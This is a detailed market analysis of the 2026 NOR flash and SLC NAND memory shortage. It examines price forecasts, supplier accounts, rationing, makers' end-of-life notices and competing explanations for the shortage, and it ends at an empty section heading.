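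Factory controllers, medical devices and cars are among the products most exposed to the shortage because they have long lives. Their makers have to keep buying the same part for years, for both production and repairs, while the large memory companies are leaving the older designs behind. TrendForce said long-lived car and industrial products face a higher risk of prolonged shortages. Some suppliers offer protection. Infineon, for example, rates its SEMPER chips for up to 25 years of data retention and has a programme to keep its flash chips available for long-lived products. But keeping a part in production does not guarantee that every customer gets as many as it orders.

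Cars rank below factory controllers mainly because car makers and their big suppliers buy in volume and can sign long-term agreements. Makers of satellites and many medical devices need few chips and can pay almost any price for them, since the memory costs so little compared with the finished product. These products still rank high because their makers cannot quickly get an approved replacement at any price. If price were the only concern, they would drop towards the bottom of the table and cheap home routers would move up.

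How freely manufacturers can change parts is the hardest factor to judge. In a survey by the memory distributor Memphis Electronic, 95% of respondents had changed their sourcing, their product designs or both within a year, according to Evertiq's *Memory shortage pushes engineers to design around availability, survey finds* (2026). This doesn't establish that they could easily replace NOR flash or SLC NAND, because the survey covered all kinds of memory, and an engineer who only found a second distributor would count the same as one who redesigned a board.

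Small companies may be at greater risk than their product group's rank suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Phison CEO thinks NAND shortages could shut down entire consumer electronics companies* reports a warning from Khein-Seng Pua, who runs Phison, that the NAND shortage could quickly put many smaller firms out of business in 2026. Pua was talking about NAND in general, and Phison sells storage products, but the reasoning also applies to NOR flash and SLC NAND. A small maker of smart doorbells may need only a cheap, common chip, but it has little influence when suppliers ration their output and may not have the cash to buy months of stock in advance.

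## Prices, deliveries and forecasts from late 2025 to December 2026

NOR flash prices started climbing later than other memory prices. Han and Chen report in *NOR flash contract prices surge, forecast for double-digit quarterly growth in 2026* that NOR flash prices rose only moderately in the fourth quarter of 2025, while DRAM and ordinary NAND prices kept rising. That November, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that Macronix was preparing to charge 30% more for NOR flash in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge* (2025) relayed this report and another that SanDisk had raised its NAND contract prices by about 50% for November alone.

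The 30% was what one maker planned to ask for, so it doesn't show what customers ended up paying.

### The first half of 2026

By late April, Macronix had raised its prices for NOR flash and SLC NAND and moved from quarterly to monthly price talks to keep up with the market, according to TrendForce's *Macronix NAND Sales Jump 382% YoY on Samsung's MLC Exit* (2026). Analysts cited in the article forecast that Macronix's contract prices for both chips would rise by nearly 100% in the second quarter.

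For NOR flash, that forecast was probably too high. Macronix's reported revenue shares and growth rates imply that its NOR sales rose by about half, from about NT$6.1 billion in the first quarter to NT$9.2 billion in the second. If prices had doubled, its NOR shipments would have fallen by about a quarter. Macronix did move some NOR capacity to eMMC in those months, but that drop would be twice the one it reported for the following quarter.

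On 16 June, TrendForce put the average market-wide rise in contract prices over the first half of the year at 100–120% for NOR flash, with larger chips rising more, and at 130–150% for SLC NAND. The half-year still had two weeks left, but makers and customers had probably agreed most second-quarter prices by then, and TrendForce repeated the NOR figure in September. These two estimates are the closest there is to a measured price for the whole market.

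Prices also seem to have risen faster as the year went on. If the whole market had paid 30% more for NOR flash in the first quarter, as Macronix planned to charge, prices would have had to rise another 54–69% in the second to reach TrendForce's total. TrendForce describes a wave of precautionary buying of SLC NAND in the second quarter, when industrial, car and network customers were rebuilding their stocks.

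### How the second-half forecasts moved

In June, TrendForce expected SLC NAND prices to rise more slowly in the second half than in the first. In July it published a much higher figure for SLC NAND, and in September it did the same for high-density NOR flash. The table lists its figures for 2026 in order of publication.

| Published | Chip | Period | Price change | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
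| June | NOR flash, all densities | First half | +100–120% | Estimate |
| June | SLC NAND | First half | +130–150% | Estimate |
| June | NOR flash, high density | Second half | +60–65% or more | Forecast |
| June | SLC NAND | Second half | +70–75% | Forecast |
| July | SLC NAND | Second half compared with first half | +120–170% | Forecast |
| September | NOR flash, 256Mb and above | Second half | +90–110% | Forecast |
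| September | NOR flash, 128Mb and below | Fourth quarter | +10–20% | Forecast |

In September, TrendForce expected large NOR chips to roughly double in price again. It expected prices of small consumer chips to rise more slowly and then level off, though at a high level. The forecast appeared on 14 September in 证券时报's *集邦咨询：下半年NOR Flash价格走势分化 高容量产品涨幅预估达90%—110%*. The third quarter was nearly over by then, so TrendForce already knew a good part of the half-year it was forecasting, having known almost none of it in July.

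*舊世代記憶體的漲價循環* (謝, 2026) summarises a report that the bank Morgan Stanley published on 16 August. The bank expected SLC NAND prices to rise by more than 50% in the third quarter and by more than 50% again in the fourth, a combined rise of more than 125%. It was more confident in this forecast than in those for other older memory types. It expected NOR flash prices to rise by 30–40% in the third quarter and to rise further in the fourth.

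Morgan Stanley also assumed that Winbond's average NOR price for 2026 would be 153% above its 2025 average, or about 2.5 times as high. This is compatible with the fourfold rise by December that TrendForce's figures imply for large chips, because a price that climbs steadily from 1.0 in January to 2.1 in June and 4.2 in December averages about 2.35 over the year.

### What the rises add up to

Successive percentage rises multiply. If a high-density NOR chip cost $1.00 at the start of 2026, a rise of 100–120% would bring it to between $2.00 and $2.20 by the end of June. A further rise of 90–110% on that higher price would bring it to between $3.80 (2.0 times 1.9) and $4.62 (2.2 times 2.1) by the end of December.

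If the September forecast holds, a maker of car displays or servers will pay about 3.8 to 4.6 times the January price for its NOR flash, compared with about 3.2 to 3.6 times under the June forecast. The September range may be a little low, because its first-half figure is an average for all NOR flash and prices for large chips rose by more than the average. Only the first-half increase is based on prices that customers had already agreed.

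The total price increase for NOR flash of 128Mb and below cannot be calculated reliably, because TrendForce's forecast for these chips covers only the fourth quarter and their prices rose by less than the average in the first half.

The same multiplication is also unreliable for SLC NAND. Multiplying TrendForce's first-half estimate (2.3 to 2.5 times) by its July forecast for the second half (2.2 to 2.7 times) gives a December price about 5.1 to 6.8 times the January price. But Evertiq reports the July forecast as a rise in the second half "compared to the first half", which could mean the rise in the average price between the two halves, not the rise from the end of June to the end of December.

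Suppose, for example, that the price of an SLC NAND chip climbs steadily from $1.00 in January to $2.40 at the end of June, averaging $1.70. The forecast second-half average, 120–170% higher, would be $3.74 to $4.59. If the price jumps to that level in early July and stays there, the chip ends the year at 3.7 to 4.6 times its January price. If it climbs steadily from July to December instead, it has to end the year at about 5.1 to 6.8 times its January price to produce the same average.

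This also makes it harder to judge how much TrendForce raised its forecast between June and July. In June it forecast a 70–75% rise during the second half. On the same assumptions, that is a rise of a little over 90% when the second half's average is compared with the first half's. Part of the apparent jump from 70–75% to 120–170% may therefore come from a different way of measuring, but the rest would still be a large upward revision.

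On 21 July, DigiTimes published Han (2026), *Niche demand drives SLC NAND prices up nearly tenfold*, whose headline gives a much larger rise than TrendForce's figures imply, even for December. TrendForce's first-half estimate accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, so prices would have had to quadruple at some other time to rise tenfold. The headline is a poor guide to what regular customers paid, because it doesn't give a starting date or chip density, or specify whether the prices are contract or spot. A tenfold rise might be measured from a low point in 2025, or apply to one very scarce chip on the spot market, while the average contract price rose far less.

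### The third quarter in company accounts

By late October, Taiwanese institutional investors had estimated that third-quarter prices rose 40–60% from the previous quarter for NOR flash, 70–100% for SLC NAND and 20–30% for eMMC, according to *旺宏股民心淌血！近4個月股價崩近5成 今法說能成救命稻草？* (黃, 2026). The companies' results, published over the following week, suggest that the estimates for NOR flash and SLC NAND were too high.

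黃 reports that Macronix's NOR revenue rose 21% in the third quarter, while its index of shipped density, which tracks how many bits it delivered, fell about 12%. Macronix therefore earned about 37% more per bit (1.21 / 0.88 = 1.375). This figure comes from actual sales, though a shift towards chips that cost more or less per bit would distort it. It is just below the investors' range and within Morgan Stanley's forecast of 30–40%.

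Winbond's flash revenue rose about 34% from the second quarter to the third, mainly because of demand for high-density NOR flash and SLC NAND (黃, 2026, *華邦電 Q3 EPS 衝7.58元、再砸731億擴廠 法說4重點一次看*). Its NOR output was growing quickly, so it probably shipped at least as much flash as in the second quarter. If it did, its average flash price rose by no more than 34%.

The best check on SLC NAND prices is Macronix's revenue from NAND other than eMMC, which rose 55% according to 黃. If prices had risen 70–100%, Macronix would have shipped 9–22% fewer bits of this memory, even though it was moving capacity from NOR flash into NAND that quarter. Some of that capacity went to eMMC, so a fall in shipments is possible, but a price rise of around 50% seems more likely to me than one near 100%.

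Timing may explain part of the gap. Chips that a maker delivers early in a quarter can still sell at the old price, so average revenue per bit lags behind the prices in the newest contracts. The investors may have been estimating those prices.

Profit margins give a rougher check over a longer period. Production costs were 86.5% of Macronix's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 29.5% a year later. If the average chip had cost the same to make in both quarters, its price would have risen 2.9-fold. The real rise was probably smaller, because a factory with few orders spreads its fixed costs over fewer chips, which would have raised the cost per chip in 2025. The same calculation gives a rise of only about 21% between the second and third quarters of 2026, although this covers everything Macronix sells, including eMMC.

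### October to early December 2026

Winbond's president, Pei-Ming Chen, said on 3 November that he expected memory prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, but warned that weaker demand for consumer electronics could slow the company's growth. He gave no percentage for flash. A week earlier, Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, had declined to forecast prices.

TrendForce forecast in September that high-density NOR flash prices would rise 90–110% over the second half of 2026. If they rose about 37% in the third quarter, as Macronix's figures suggest, they have to rise a further 38–53% in the fourth to meet that forecast.

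Macronix's October sales showed no sign of such a jump. Its revenue was NT$8.41 billion, more than three times that of October 2025 but only 0.55% above September, according to a revenue notice on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. That was about 4% above the monthly average for the third quarter. One investor forecast put Macronix's fourth-quarter revenue growth at about 20%, which would require November and December to average NT$10.3 billion. One month's revenue is weak evidence about prices, since shipments vary and the total includes eMMC. But Macronix negotiates prices monthly and its output is limited, so a large price rise in October should have been visible in its revenue.

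TrendForce has also lowered a forecast quickly. In early October it expected contract prices for NAND as a whole to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By the end of November it had cut this to 8–13%, 권 (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. The contract price of the standard NAND used in memory cards and USB drives fell 8% that month, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). None of these figures measures SLC NAND or NOR flash, but they make a forecast from July look dated, and the top of TrendForce's range for SLC NAND is the least reliable figure.

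### How TrendForce gathers its prices

TrendForce's researchers produce the estimates and forecasts in the table above. Its news desk works independently of them and mostly relays newspaper reports. Macronix's planned 30% rise and the analysts' forecast of nearly 100% both came through the news desk, so they don't confirm the researchers' figures and weren't produced by the same method.

Evertiq attributes the July forecast to TrendForce's "memory pricing survey" but does not give the sample size or explain how TrendForce weights the answers. Firms that run such surveys generally ask makers and their larger customers what prices they have agreed and average the replies. Contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check individual answers. TrendForce's public statements on these two chips give percentages but no dollar prices, so a buyer cannot compare its own quote with the average.

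An average price increase can hide large differences between products and buyers. TrendForce expected prices of industrial-grade and car-grade SLC NAND to rise faster than the 70–75% average it forecast in June. A small company that buys a few thousand chips through a distributor may pay much more than a router maker with a contract, and a survey of large customers would not show this. It would also not show harsher terms, such as payment in advance or a higher minimum order, if the price per chip stayed the same.

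Makers have a reason to tell TrendForce that prices are about to double, because they benefit if customers believe it, and buyers have the opposite incentive. A published forecast may also affect the next price talks, because a salesperson can cite it. TrendForce presumably tries to correct for this by asking both sides, but the third-quarter accounts of Macronix and Winbond are still a useful check because they record what customers actually paid.

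The most serious gap in the average price is that it leaves out buyers who get no chips, because an order that a maker turns down has no price.

### Lead times and rationing

Far fewer figures are available for deliveries than for prices. TrendForce reported in June that NOR flash had been among the first memory products to have longer lead times (the wait between order and delivery) and among the first that suppliers put on allocation. It did not say how many weeks customers were waiting.

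Macronix said it takes about five to six months to make a chip, according to 鉅亨網's *【旺宏法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/27* (2026), an AI-written summary of the company's October call with investors. If Macronix has not yet started a customer's chips, the customer has to wait that long plus any time in the queue. Some orders should move faster, because Macronix keeps partly finished chips and completes them once a customer orders. Its inventory grew by about 18% in the third quarter to NT$11.5 billion, mostly in such unfinished goods.

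Shipments show the rationing more clearly. Macronix's NOR deliveries fell 12%, which Wu attributed to moving capacity to NAND rather than to weaker demand. If the data-centre customers that Macronix served first received at least as many bits as in the second quarter, combined deliveries to its other customers fell by more than 12%.

Winbond supplies customers with long-term contracts first, according to 三立新聞網's *華邦電第四季市場冷？ 公司解釋了* (2026). Macronix had signed no long-term agreements by late October, and Wu said he would accept only ones fair to both sides. The company decides for itself who gets its chips, favouring important uses and long-standing customers.

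Without long-term agreements, a chipmaker can raise prices quickly in a shortage, so Morgan Stanley did not count the lack of such agreements against the Taiwanese companies. 謝 points out that prices can also fall faster once supply recovers. For a manufacturer that needs chips for next year's production, the lack of a guaranteed volume may matter more than the price. A new customer ordering NOR flash from Macronix in early December 2026 would have had no guaranteed share of the company's output, and chips not yet in production would not have arrived before May 2027.

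## Three views of the shortage

People in the industry disagree about why NOR flash and SLC NAND became scarce. A company that needs these chips for 2027 can sign a multi-year contract, wait for prices to fall, or redesign its product around another part, and the best choice depends on the cause of the shortage. The structural view is that AI has changed what memory factories are used for, so small, old-design chips will stay scarce. The cycle view is that this is a memory boom like earlier ones and prices will fall afterward. The exit view is that the large makers were already leaving a small, low-margin business and AI only sped up their departure.

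Few people hold just one of these views. Macronix's chairman expects the shortage to last through 2030, while its president has warned about the next downturn. TrendForce calls the shortage of NOR flash and SLC NAND structural but expects the rest of the NAND market to ease in 2027.

### The structural view

TrendForce makes the fullest case that the shortage is structural. *Mature Memory Structural Shortage* (June 2026) argues that memory makers have moved investment to high-value chips, leaving older processes short of capacity. Car makers and other buyers who need very reliable memory can't easily do without NOR flash and SLC NAND, so higher prices do little to reduce demand. TrendForce expects a "price plateau", with prices staying near their historic peaks and drifting upwards in busy seasons. The structural view could therefore be right even if prices stop rising, as long as they don't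 fall much.

AI also adds to demand for the chips themselves. An AI server needs three to five times as much NOR flash as an ordinary server, according to TrendForce research relayed by 蘇. This is partly because AI servers contain many retimers, chips that restore fast signals weakened by crossing a circuit board, and each retimer loads its code from its own NOR chip. Winbond's president, Pei-Ming Chen, said in August that one rack of AI servers may hold 500 to 600 NOR chips, according to TrendForce's *Winbond Says Customers Seek LTAs Through 2030* (2026). If all were 512Mb parts, the rack would use as much NOR flash as 4,000 to 4,800 home routers with 64Mb chips. The real figure is probably lower because retimer code doesn't need such a large chip.

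For SLC NAND, the argument relies more on shrinking supply. TrendForce said in June that demand for most SLC NAND products was growing only modestly while supply kept declining. A month later it described "surging demand". The added demand came mainly from industrial, car and network customers who could not get enough MLC NAND and had begun moving to 4Gb and 8Gb SLC chips, according to *Niche Demand and MLC Migration to Drive SLC NAND Prices up 120–170%* (2026) on DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price site.

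TrendForce's argument about NOR flash also changed over the summer. In June it rested partly on suppliers having announced no significant expansion. By September, TrendForce acknowledged that Taiwanese and Chinese suppliers had raised their spending and were expanding, but argued that the new capacity would take time to help. This is a weaker claim because it implies that the shortage will end when the new lines are ready, whereas the June argument implied no obvious end.

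Winbond's president, James Chen, goes further than TrendForce. By February, Winbond had sold all its capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to TrendForce's *Winbond Expects DRAM Prices to Jump Nearly 4× by June 2026* (2026). Chen said then that the gap between supply and demand was even larger for SLC NAND than for DDR4, an older type of DRAM. In June, he told DIGITIMES that AI was turning memory from an inventory risk into a "strategic resource" (Han, *Winbond sees AI making memory a strategic resource*, 2026). He argued that companies keep few spare chips in a weak market because they lose money on them as prices fall. When a missing chip can delay a whole product, running out costs far more than overstocking, so customers secure their supply earlier.

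By August, Winbond expected the memory market to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Some customers were already negotiating agreements for 2029 and 2030. These negotiations are better evidence of a lasting shortage than a seller's forecast. However, Winbond was speaking about memory in general, and some of the agreements may be for DRAM.

Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, gives the longest forecast. He said in early November that the shortage would continue through 2030 and that prices were unlikely to weaken because production capacity was becoming scarce (Han, 2026, *Macronix sees new memory strategy emerging within 6 months*). His company has frozen its own NOR expansion (Han, 2026, *Macronix halts NOR expansion, phases out ROM*). Wu and Chen both benefit if customers believe the shortage will last. Adata, a Taiwanese memory company also making record profits, was more cautious in August and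 expected NAND shortages to continue at least through the first half of 2027.

### The cycle view

The cycle view begins with buyers stockpiling chips when they fear running out. Suppose a router maker uses 100,000 chips a quarter and keeps one quarter's supply in stock. Because of the shortage, it decides to keep two, so it orders 200,000 chips for the next quarter, although it is selling no more routers than before. Its supplier sees orders double and buys new machines. A year or two later, the machines are running and chips are easier to get, so the router maker returns to one quarter's stock by ordering nothing for a quarter. If many customers do this at the same time, orders collapse just as the new capacity arrives.

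High prices can also reduce real demand, as companies cancel products or use less memory in them. Winbond's chairman, Arthur Chiao, came close to this argument in November. *Winbond chairman urges restraint in memory rally, expects 30-month bonuses* (Chen, 2026) reports that he said memory prices and profits should rise no further, because a market in which memory companies thrive while other industries struggle is bad for consumers and the economy. He was calling for restraint, however, and did not forecast a fall.

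In July, after a quarter of record profit margins, Macronix's president, Chih-Yuan Lu, called long-term agreements a double-edged sword that could conceal a reversal, according to DIGITIMES's *旺宏盧志遠：毛利率8成「指日可待」 LTA恐成雙面刃藏反轉* (2026). The English version, Han (2026), *Macronix sees 80% gross margin within reach*, describes the danger as a deeper memory downturn. The agreements could contribute to one by encouraging makers to add capacity and by obliging customers to take chips even when their own sales drop. Lu gave no date for a downturn, and in September he was still crediting an AI-driven memory "supercycle" for his company's sales, according to 三立新聞網's *8月營收狂飆218%！「這檔」單月衝破81億再創新高 毛利率暴衝直逼七成* (2026).

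According to 謝, Morgan Stanley's August report assumed that average NOR prices would rise 39% at Winbond and 28% at Macronix in 2027, then stay flat at both companies in 2028. 謝 concludes that even a bank recommending these shares assumed the price rises would end.

The rises may end sooner than those annual figures suggest. If the NOR price at the start of 2026 is set to 1.0, averages of 1.3 in the first quarter and 2.1 in the second would be in line with Macronix's planned increase and TrendForce's half-year estimate. The middle of Morgan Stanley's forecast range would then put the third quarter at about 2.8. The bank expected a further rise in the fourth quarter, and a 20% rise would bring the price to 3.4. The 2026 average would then be 2.4, and a 2027 average 39% higher would be about 3.35, slightly below the price at the end of 2026. With a fourth-quarter rise of 10%, the 2027 average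 would be 4% above the year-end price, and with 30% it would be about 6% below. The bank's model is therefore consistent with prices roughly levelling off around the end of 2026.

Morgan Stanley kept its positive rating on Winbond and Macronix and expected SLC NAND supply to stay tight, possibly into 2027. But it said the balance of risks had shifted towards its pessimistic case, and it named a NOR downturn caused by weaker demand as a risk for Winbond. In its pessimistic case for Macronix, NOR prices stay flat, prices of older types of NAND rise only mildly, and the shares are worth NT$100.

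Macronix's shares closed at NT$99.5 on 22 October, having lost almost half their value since June. The fall may not support the cycle view, although it appears to. 黃 reports that one Taiwanese broker cut its target price because of limited capacity, low inventory and slow progress in raising eMMC yields. Those are reasons to expect Macronix to supply fewer chips, but they don't imply that chip prices will fall.

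Most forecasts of falling prices concern other kinds of memory. *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects contract prices for consumer NAND to drop. In July, TrendForce expected overall NAND supply to overtake demand in the second half of 2027. It warned that prices could then come under pressure, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). TrendForce has since moved that date earlier, judging by the title of a 17 November report, "Enterprise SSD Cuts Pull NAND Price Drop to 2Q27", listed on the page *2026 AI Server Market Trends*.

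### The last NOR flash cycle

Supporters of the cycle view can point to what happened after the pandemic. In 2021, product makers struggled to get chips of every kind and ordered more than they needed, and NOR flash prices rose. In 2022, sales of phones, PCs and televisions weakened. Product makers used up the chips they had before ordering more, and NOR prices fell through 2023 and stayed low in 2024.

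Published NOR prices for those years are patchy, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but company accounts give some idea of its effect. Winbond, the largest NOR maker, lost NT$678 million in the last quarter of 2024, though it also sells DRAM and other chips. Macronix was still reversing old write-downs in 2026, mostly on NOR flash, according to 黃. A company writes down its stock when it expects to sell it for less than it cost, often because prices have dropped or the chips are getting old, so Macronix had probably expected to sell some of its NOR flash at a loss. The recovery was slow at first, with Winbond's average NOR price rising only 9% in 2025 by Morgan Stanley's figures.

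NAND prices followed a similar path. In early 2023, TrendForce forecast that average NAND prices would fall 5–10% in the second quarter because the market was oversupplied even after makers had cut production (The Asia Business Daily, *NAND Prices Fall 5-10% in 2Q... Rebound Expected in 4Q*). Two years later, after another glut and more production cuts, TrendForce expected NAND wafer prices to rise 10–15% in one quarter (I-Connect007, *NAND Flash Prices Begin to Recover in 2Q25*).

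The comparison with 2021 is limited because AI data centres bought far less NOR flash then, and because a structural shortage would look much like an ordinary boom in its first year.

### The exit view

Fewer people openly argue for the exit view. Most of its support comes from people who describe what the large makers have done but rarely claim that the makers would have done the same without AI.

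In June, Chia-Kun Chang, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module maker Apacer, called the production shifts by the three major makers irreversible and said that DRAM and flash would therefore stay in short supply, according to Han (2026), in *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027*. The three are presumably Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Calling the shifts irreversible implies that the makers would not return to the old products even if AI stopped outbidding other customers for factory space.

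Wu of Macronix, a competitor, said in October that Samsung, Kioxia and others were shifting resources to high-capacity products, creating an opening in low-density NAND. He added that Macronix was too small to fill the gap, so customers would also look for other suppliers.

The market's small size helps explain why a large company would leave it. TechInsights's forecast for 2026 leaves only about $7 billion for all memory other than DRAM and NAND, including NOR flash. SLC NAND counts as NAND but is a tiny part of it.

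Technical progress also leads manufacturers to stop making small chips, with or without AI. TrendForce's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash and AI Upgrades* (2026) forecast that the average phone's storage would grow 4.8% in 2026 despite higher NAND prices, partly because chip makers were discontinuing low-capacity chips as they upgraded their processes. This pressure is much stronger at SLC NAND's capacities. Advanced 3D NAND holds roughly 20 gigabits per square millimetre at three bits per cell. At one bit per cell, the memory cells of an 8Gb chip would need little more than one square millimetre, and its control circuits and electrical contacts could take up more room than the cells. A manufacturer that has moved entirely to 3D NAND therefore has no cheap way to keep making the small chips its old customers want.

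There is also a precedent in NOR flash. Micron and Cypress pulled back from cheap, low-density NOR around 2017, years before the AI boom.

"Low-margin", the exit view's term for these chips, was accurate in 2024, but by the third quarter of 2026 Macronix was keeping about 70% of its revenue after production costs. If the large makers left because margins were low, some of them might now want to return.

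### Where the views part

The views differ first on the cause. The structural view implies that these chips would have stayed easy to get without the AI boom, while the exit view implies that they would have become scarce anyway, only later. The cycle view is consistent with AI having started the shortage, but on this view stockpiling has made demand look larger than it is.

The three views also differ on how long the shortage will last. In Wu's version of the structural view, it lasts through 2030, although a collapse in AI spending could end it early by making the older chips attractive to produce again. On the cycle view, it ends when new capacity arrives and customers start using up their stocks. The exit view implies a gradual and uneven recovery as smaller specialists and Chinese companies replace the lost output. On that view, an AI slump would help less because the large makers would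 not return to producing these chips.

The remaining disagreement is about how easily product makers can switch to other parts. TrendForce argues that specifications and approval tests tie industrial and car customers to particular chips. But it also describes customers moving from MLC to SLC NAND, so some can switch, at least to a more durable chip. The cycle view assumes that buyers are fairly flexible, because otherwise high prices would not weaken demand. On the exit view, many buyers have to switch because their old part is going out of production.

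Proponents of these views have made few firm predictions for 2027. Winbond expects a tighter market, and Wu expects prices to hold. The cycle view's timing has to come from TrendForce's forecasts for NAND as a whole. The tests below are more specific than any of these predictions. In them, "prices" means contract prices for SLC NAND and for NOR flash of 256Mb and above, and each test compares these with their level in the fourth quarter of 2026.

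| View | Prediction for 2027 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Prices hold or rise all year, and suppliers keep rationing | Prices fall for two quarters in a row while AI spending is still growing |
| Cycle | Prices peak by the middle of the year, then fall as customers use up their stocks | Prices end the year no lower, and customers without contracts still can't get chips |
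| Exit | Samsung, Kioxia and Micron add no capacity for small chips, and any relief comes from specialists and Chinese makers | One of the three returns to small chips, or an AI slowdown quickly brings their output back |

Flat prices throughout 2027 would do little to show whether the structural or the cycle view is right, because they would be consistent with both TrendForce's plateau and Morgan Stanley's model. Deliveries would then be a better test than prices. If a small company without a contract can order chips and receive them on a normal schedule, the shortage is over, even if the price is still high.

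## Whether AI demand took the capacity

According to the headline of Stokel-Walker's article, chipmakers were moving capacity from NOR flash and SLC NAND to more profitable products, which TrendForce identified in June as HBM and advanced 3D NAND. For most NOR flash, this can't have happened directly, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM but the leading NOR makers, Winbond, GigaDevice and Macronix, do not. If demand for AI memory took capacity from NOR flash, it did so mainly because customers who lost one supplier turned to another.

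### The large makers' exit from flat NAND

When a maker stops producing a chip, it sends customers an end-of-life notice with a last date for orders and a later one for deliveries. Samsung, formerly the largest supplier of MLC NAND, announced the end of life of its MLC products in March 2025, according to TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026). Kioxia followed a year later with a notice that means it will leave 2D NAND entirely by 2029, according to a Taiwanese report relayed in TrendForce's *Kioxia Reportedly Exits 2D NAND Market* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia discontinues 2D NAND products, last shipments to be made in 2028* lists the affected parts, which include SLC NAND that Kioxia has made on a 32nm process since 2009.

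Micron issued three narrower notices in under three weeks. *End of Life for Select eMMC v5.1 Automotive Parts* (2026) covers four parts for cars. *End of Life of Select DRAM 80s/100s, NAND 60s and NOR 60s* (2026) is the most relevant to this shortage. *End of Life of Select NAND and LPDDR4 DRAM Components* (2026) mostly covers mobile DRAM and larger storage chips.

| Maker | Date of notice | Products | Last orders | Last shipments |
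|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | March 2025 | MLC NAND | Not published | June 2026 |
| Micron | 16 January 2026 | Some automotive eMMC | 16 January 2027 | 16 July 2027 |
| Micron | 30 January 2026 | Some SLC NAND, NOR flash and older DRAM | 31 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 |
| Micron | 2 February 2026 | Some NAND, eMMC and mobile DRAM | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |
| Kioxia | 31 March 2026 | 2D NAND (SLC, MLC and TLC) and 64-layer 3D NAND | 30 September 2026 | 31 December 2028 |

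SK hynix is missing from the table because it made its main move to 3D NAND earlier. *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND* (Li and Chen, 2026) dates the change to fully 3D product ranges at SK hynix and Micron to between 2020 and 2022. "Fully" must be an overstatement, since TrendForce reported in January 2026 that both companies still made some MLC NAND for existing customers, and the 1Gb to 8Gb SLC chips in Micron's notice are almost certainly 2D. But most of the change came before the race to build AI data centres accelerated in 2023.

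Samsung's notice is harder to attribute to AI demand. By March 2025 AI companies were already buying all the HBM they could get, but ordinary NAND was cheap and its makers had been cutting production to raise prices. Nobody was then outbidding MLC customers for NAND capacity. TrendForce's *MLC NAND Spot Prices Reportedly Triple Since Late 2025* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's explanation that weak profits pushed MLC out of the market, which fits the timing better than AI demand does.

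The notices Micron and Kioxia issued in the middle of the boom don't explain a lack of chips in 2026, because both companies promised deliveries into 2027 or 2028. Either company may already have been making fewer old chips, but the notices include no output figures.

The parts list in Micron's notice of 30 January also makes the move look less like a complete exit. It gives a replacement for all 29 NOR parts and for 16 of the 34 packaged SLC NAND parts. Many of the NAND replacements are newer versions of the same chip, with only the last letters of the part number changed. For the other 18 NAND parts, customers have to ask a salesperson. Micron gives its reason only vaguely, as "Supply Flexibility/Security". It was much clearer about why it was closing Crucial, its consumer brand. In Tom's Hardware's *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot*, Micron's Sumit Sadana attributes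 that decision to AI-driven growth in data centres and the need to supply larger customers. Since Micron cited AI in that case, its failure to mention AI in the SLC NAND and NOR notice is weak evidence that AI was not the main reason there.

The best figure for the size of the withdrawal is TrendForce's January forecast that world MLC NAND capacity would fall 41.7% in 2026. If Samsung ran normally until the end of March and then stopped, while every other maker held steady, Samsung would have needed about 56% of the previous year's capacity to cause a fall that large (0.417 ÷ 0.75). That is possible for the market leader, though cuts elsewhere may have contributed. TrendForce has published no such percentage for SLC NAND, saying only that supply "contracted significantly" in the first half of 2026 as several international vendors gradually left.

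### Turning a NAND line into a DRAM line

Samsung's last 2D NAND line was Line 12 at Hwaseong, south of Seoul. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet The Elec that the line handled about 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, and that the company planned to convert it into an "end fab" for 1c DRAM, Samsung's newest type of DRAM. An end fab does the late steps on a wafer, mainly adding the metal wiring above transistors and memory cells made on another line. TrendForce reports that a gradual shutdown began in March 2026.

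Samsung uses 1c DRAM in its latest HBM and also plans to use it in ordinary servers. It was therefore replacing older flash production with AI memory. The line it was closing had three to four times Macronix's total capacity, which Macronix's chairman put at around 25,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce.

A good technical objection to linking HBM with the NAND shortage is that companies can't make NAND and DRAM wafers interchangeably on the same equipment, so more DRAM equipment would not produce more NAND. A DRAM cell holds its charge in a tall, narrow capacitor, which a NAND cell doesn't have, and the finest layers of 1c DRAM need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which NAND lines don't use. On this argument, AI causes both the DRAM and NAND shortages, but separately, because cloud companies buy both HBM and solid-state drives.

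The objection is right for a running line, which can't switch from NAND to HBM wafers within a month. But Samsung chose to empty an old factory and install other machines. This is much quicker than putting up a new factory, which takes years, because the building already has filtered air, a vibration-proof floor, and supplies of power, gases and very pure water. The wiring stage probably made the job easier too, because machines that deposit and polish metal do similar work whatever kind of cell lies underneath. Samsung has not published how many of the old tools it kept.

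The Elec expected Samsung's plant in Xi'an, China, to replace the volume lost in the closure. That plant is changing from 128-layer NAND to more than 200 layers, so it can replace the total bits but not the low-capacity planar chips. Buyers of 16Gb MLC chips for factory controllers would therefore lose a supplier, though the closure would hardly affect buyers of dense storage.

Samsung would probably have closed Line 12 within a few years anyway. Li and Chen say its products were mostly for cheap storage such as USB drives, a market that had already moved to 3D NAND. The AI boom gave Samsung a profitable use for the building and may have led it to close the line sooner. It also left Samsung with no reason to give MLC customers more time, and rivals with no reason to take over the business.

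Neither report mentions SLC NAND or NOR flash among the line's products. AI memory displaced MLC NAND there, and the effect on other chips depends on what Samsung's customers switched to.

### MLC buyers who moved to SLC NAND

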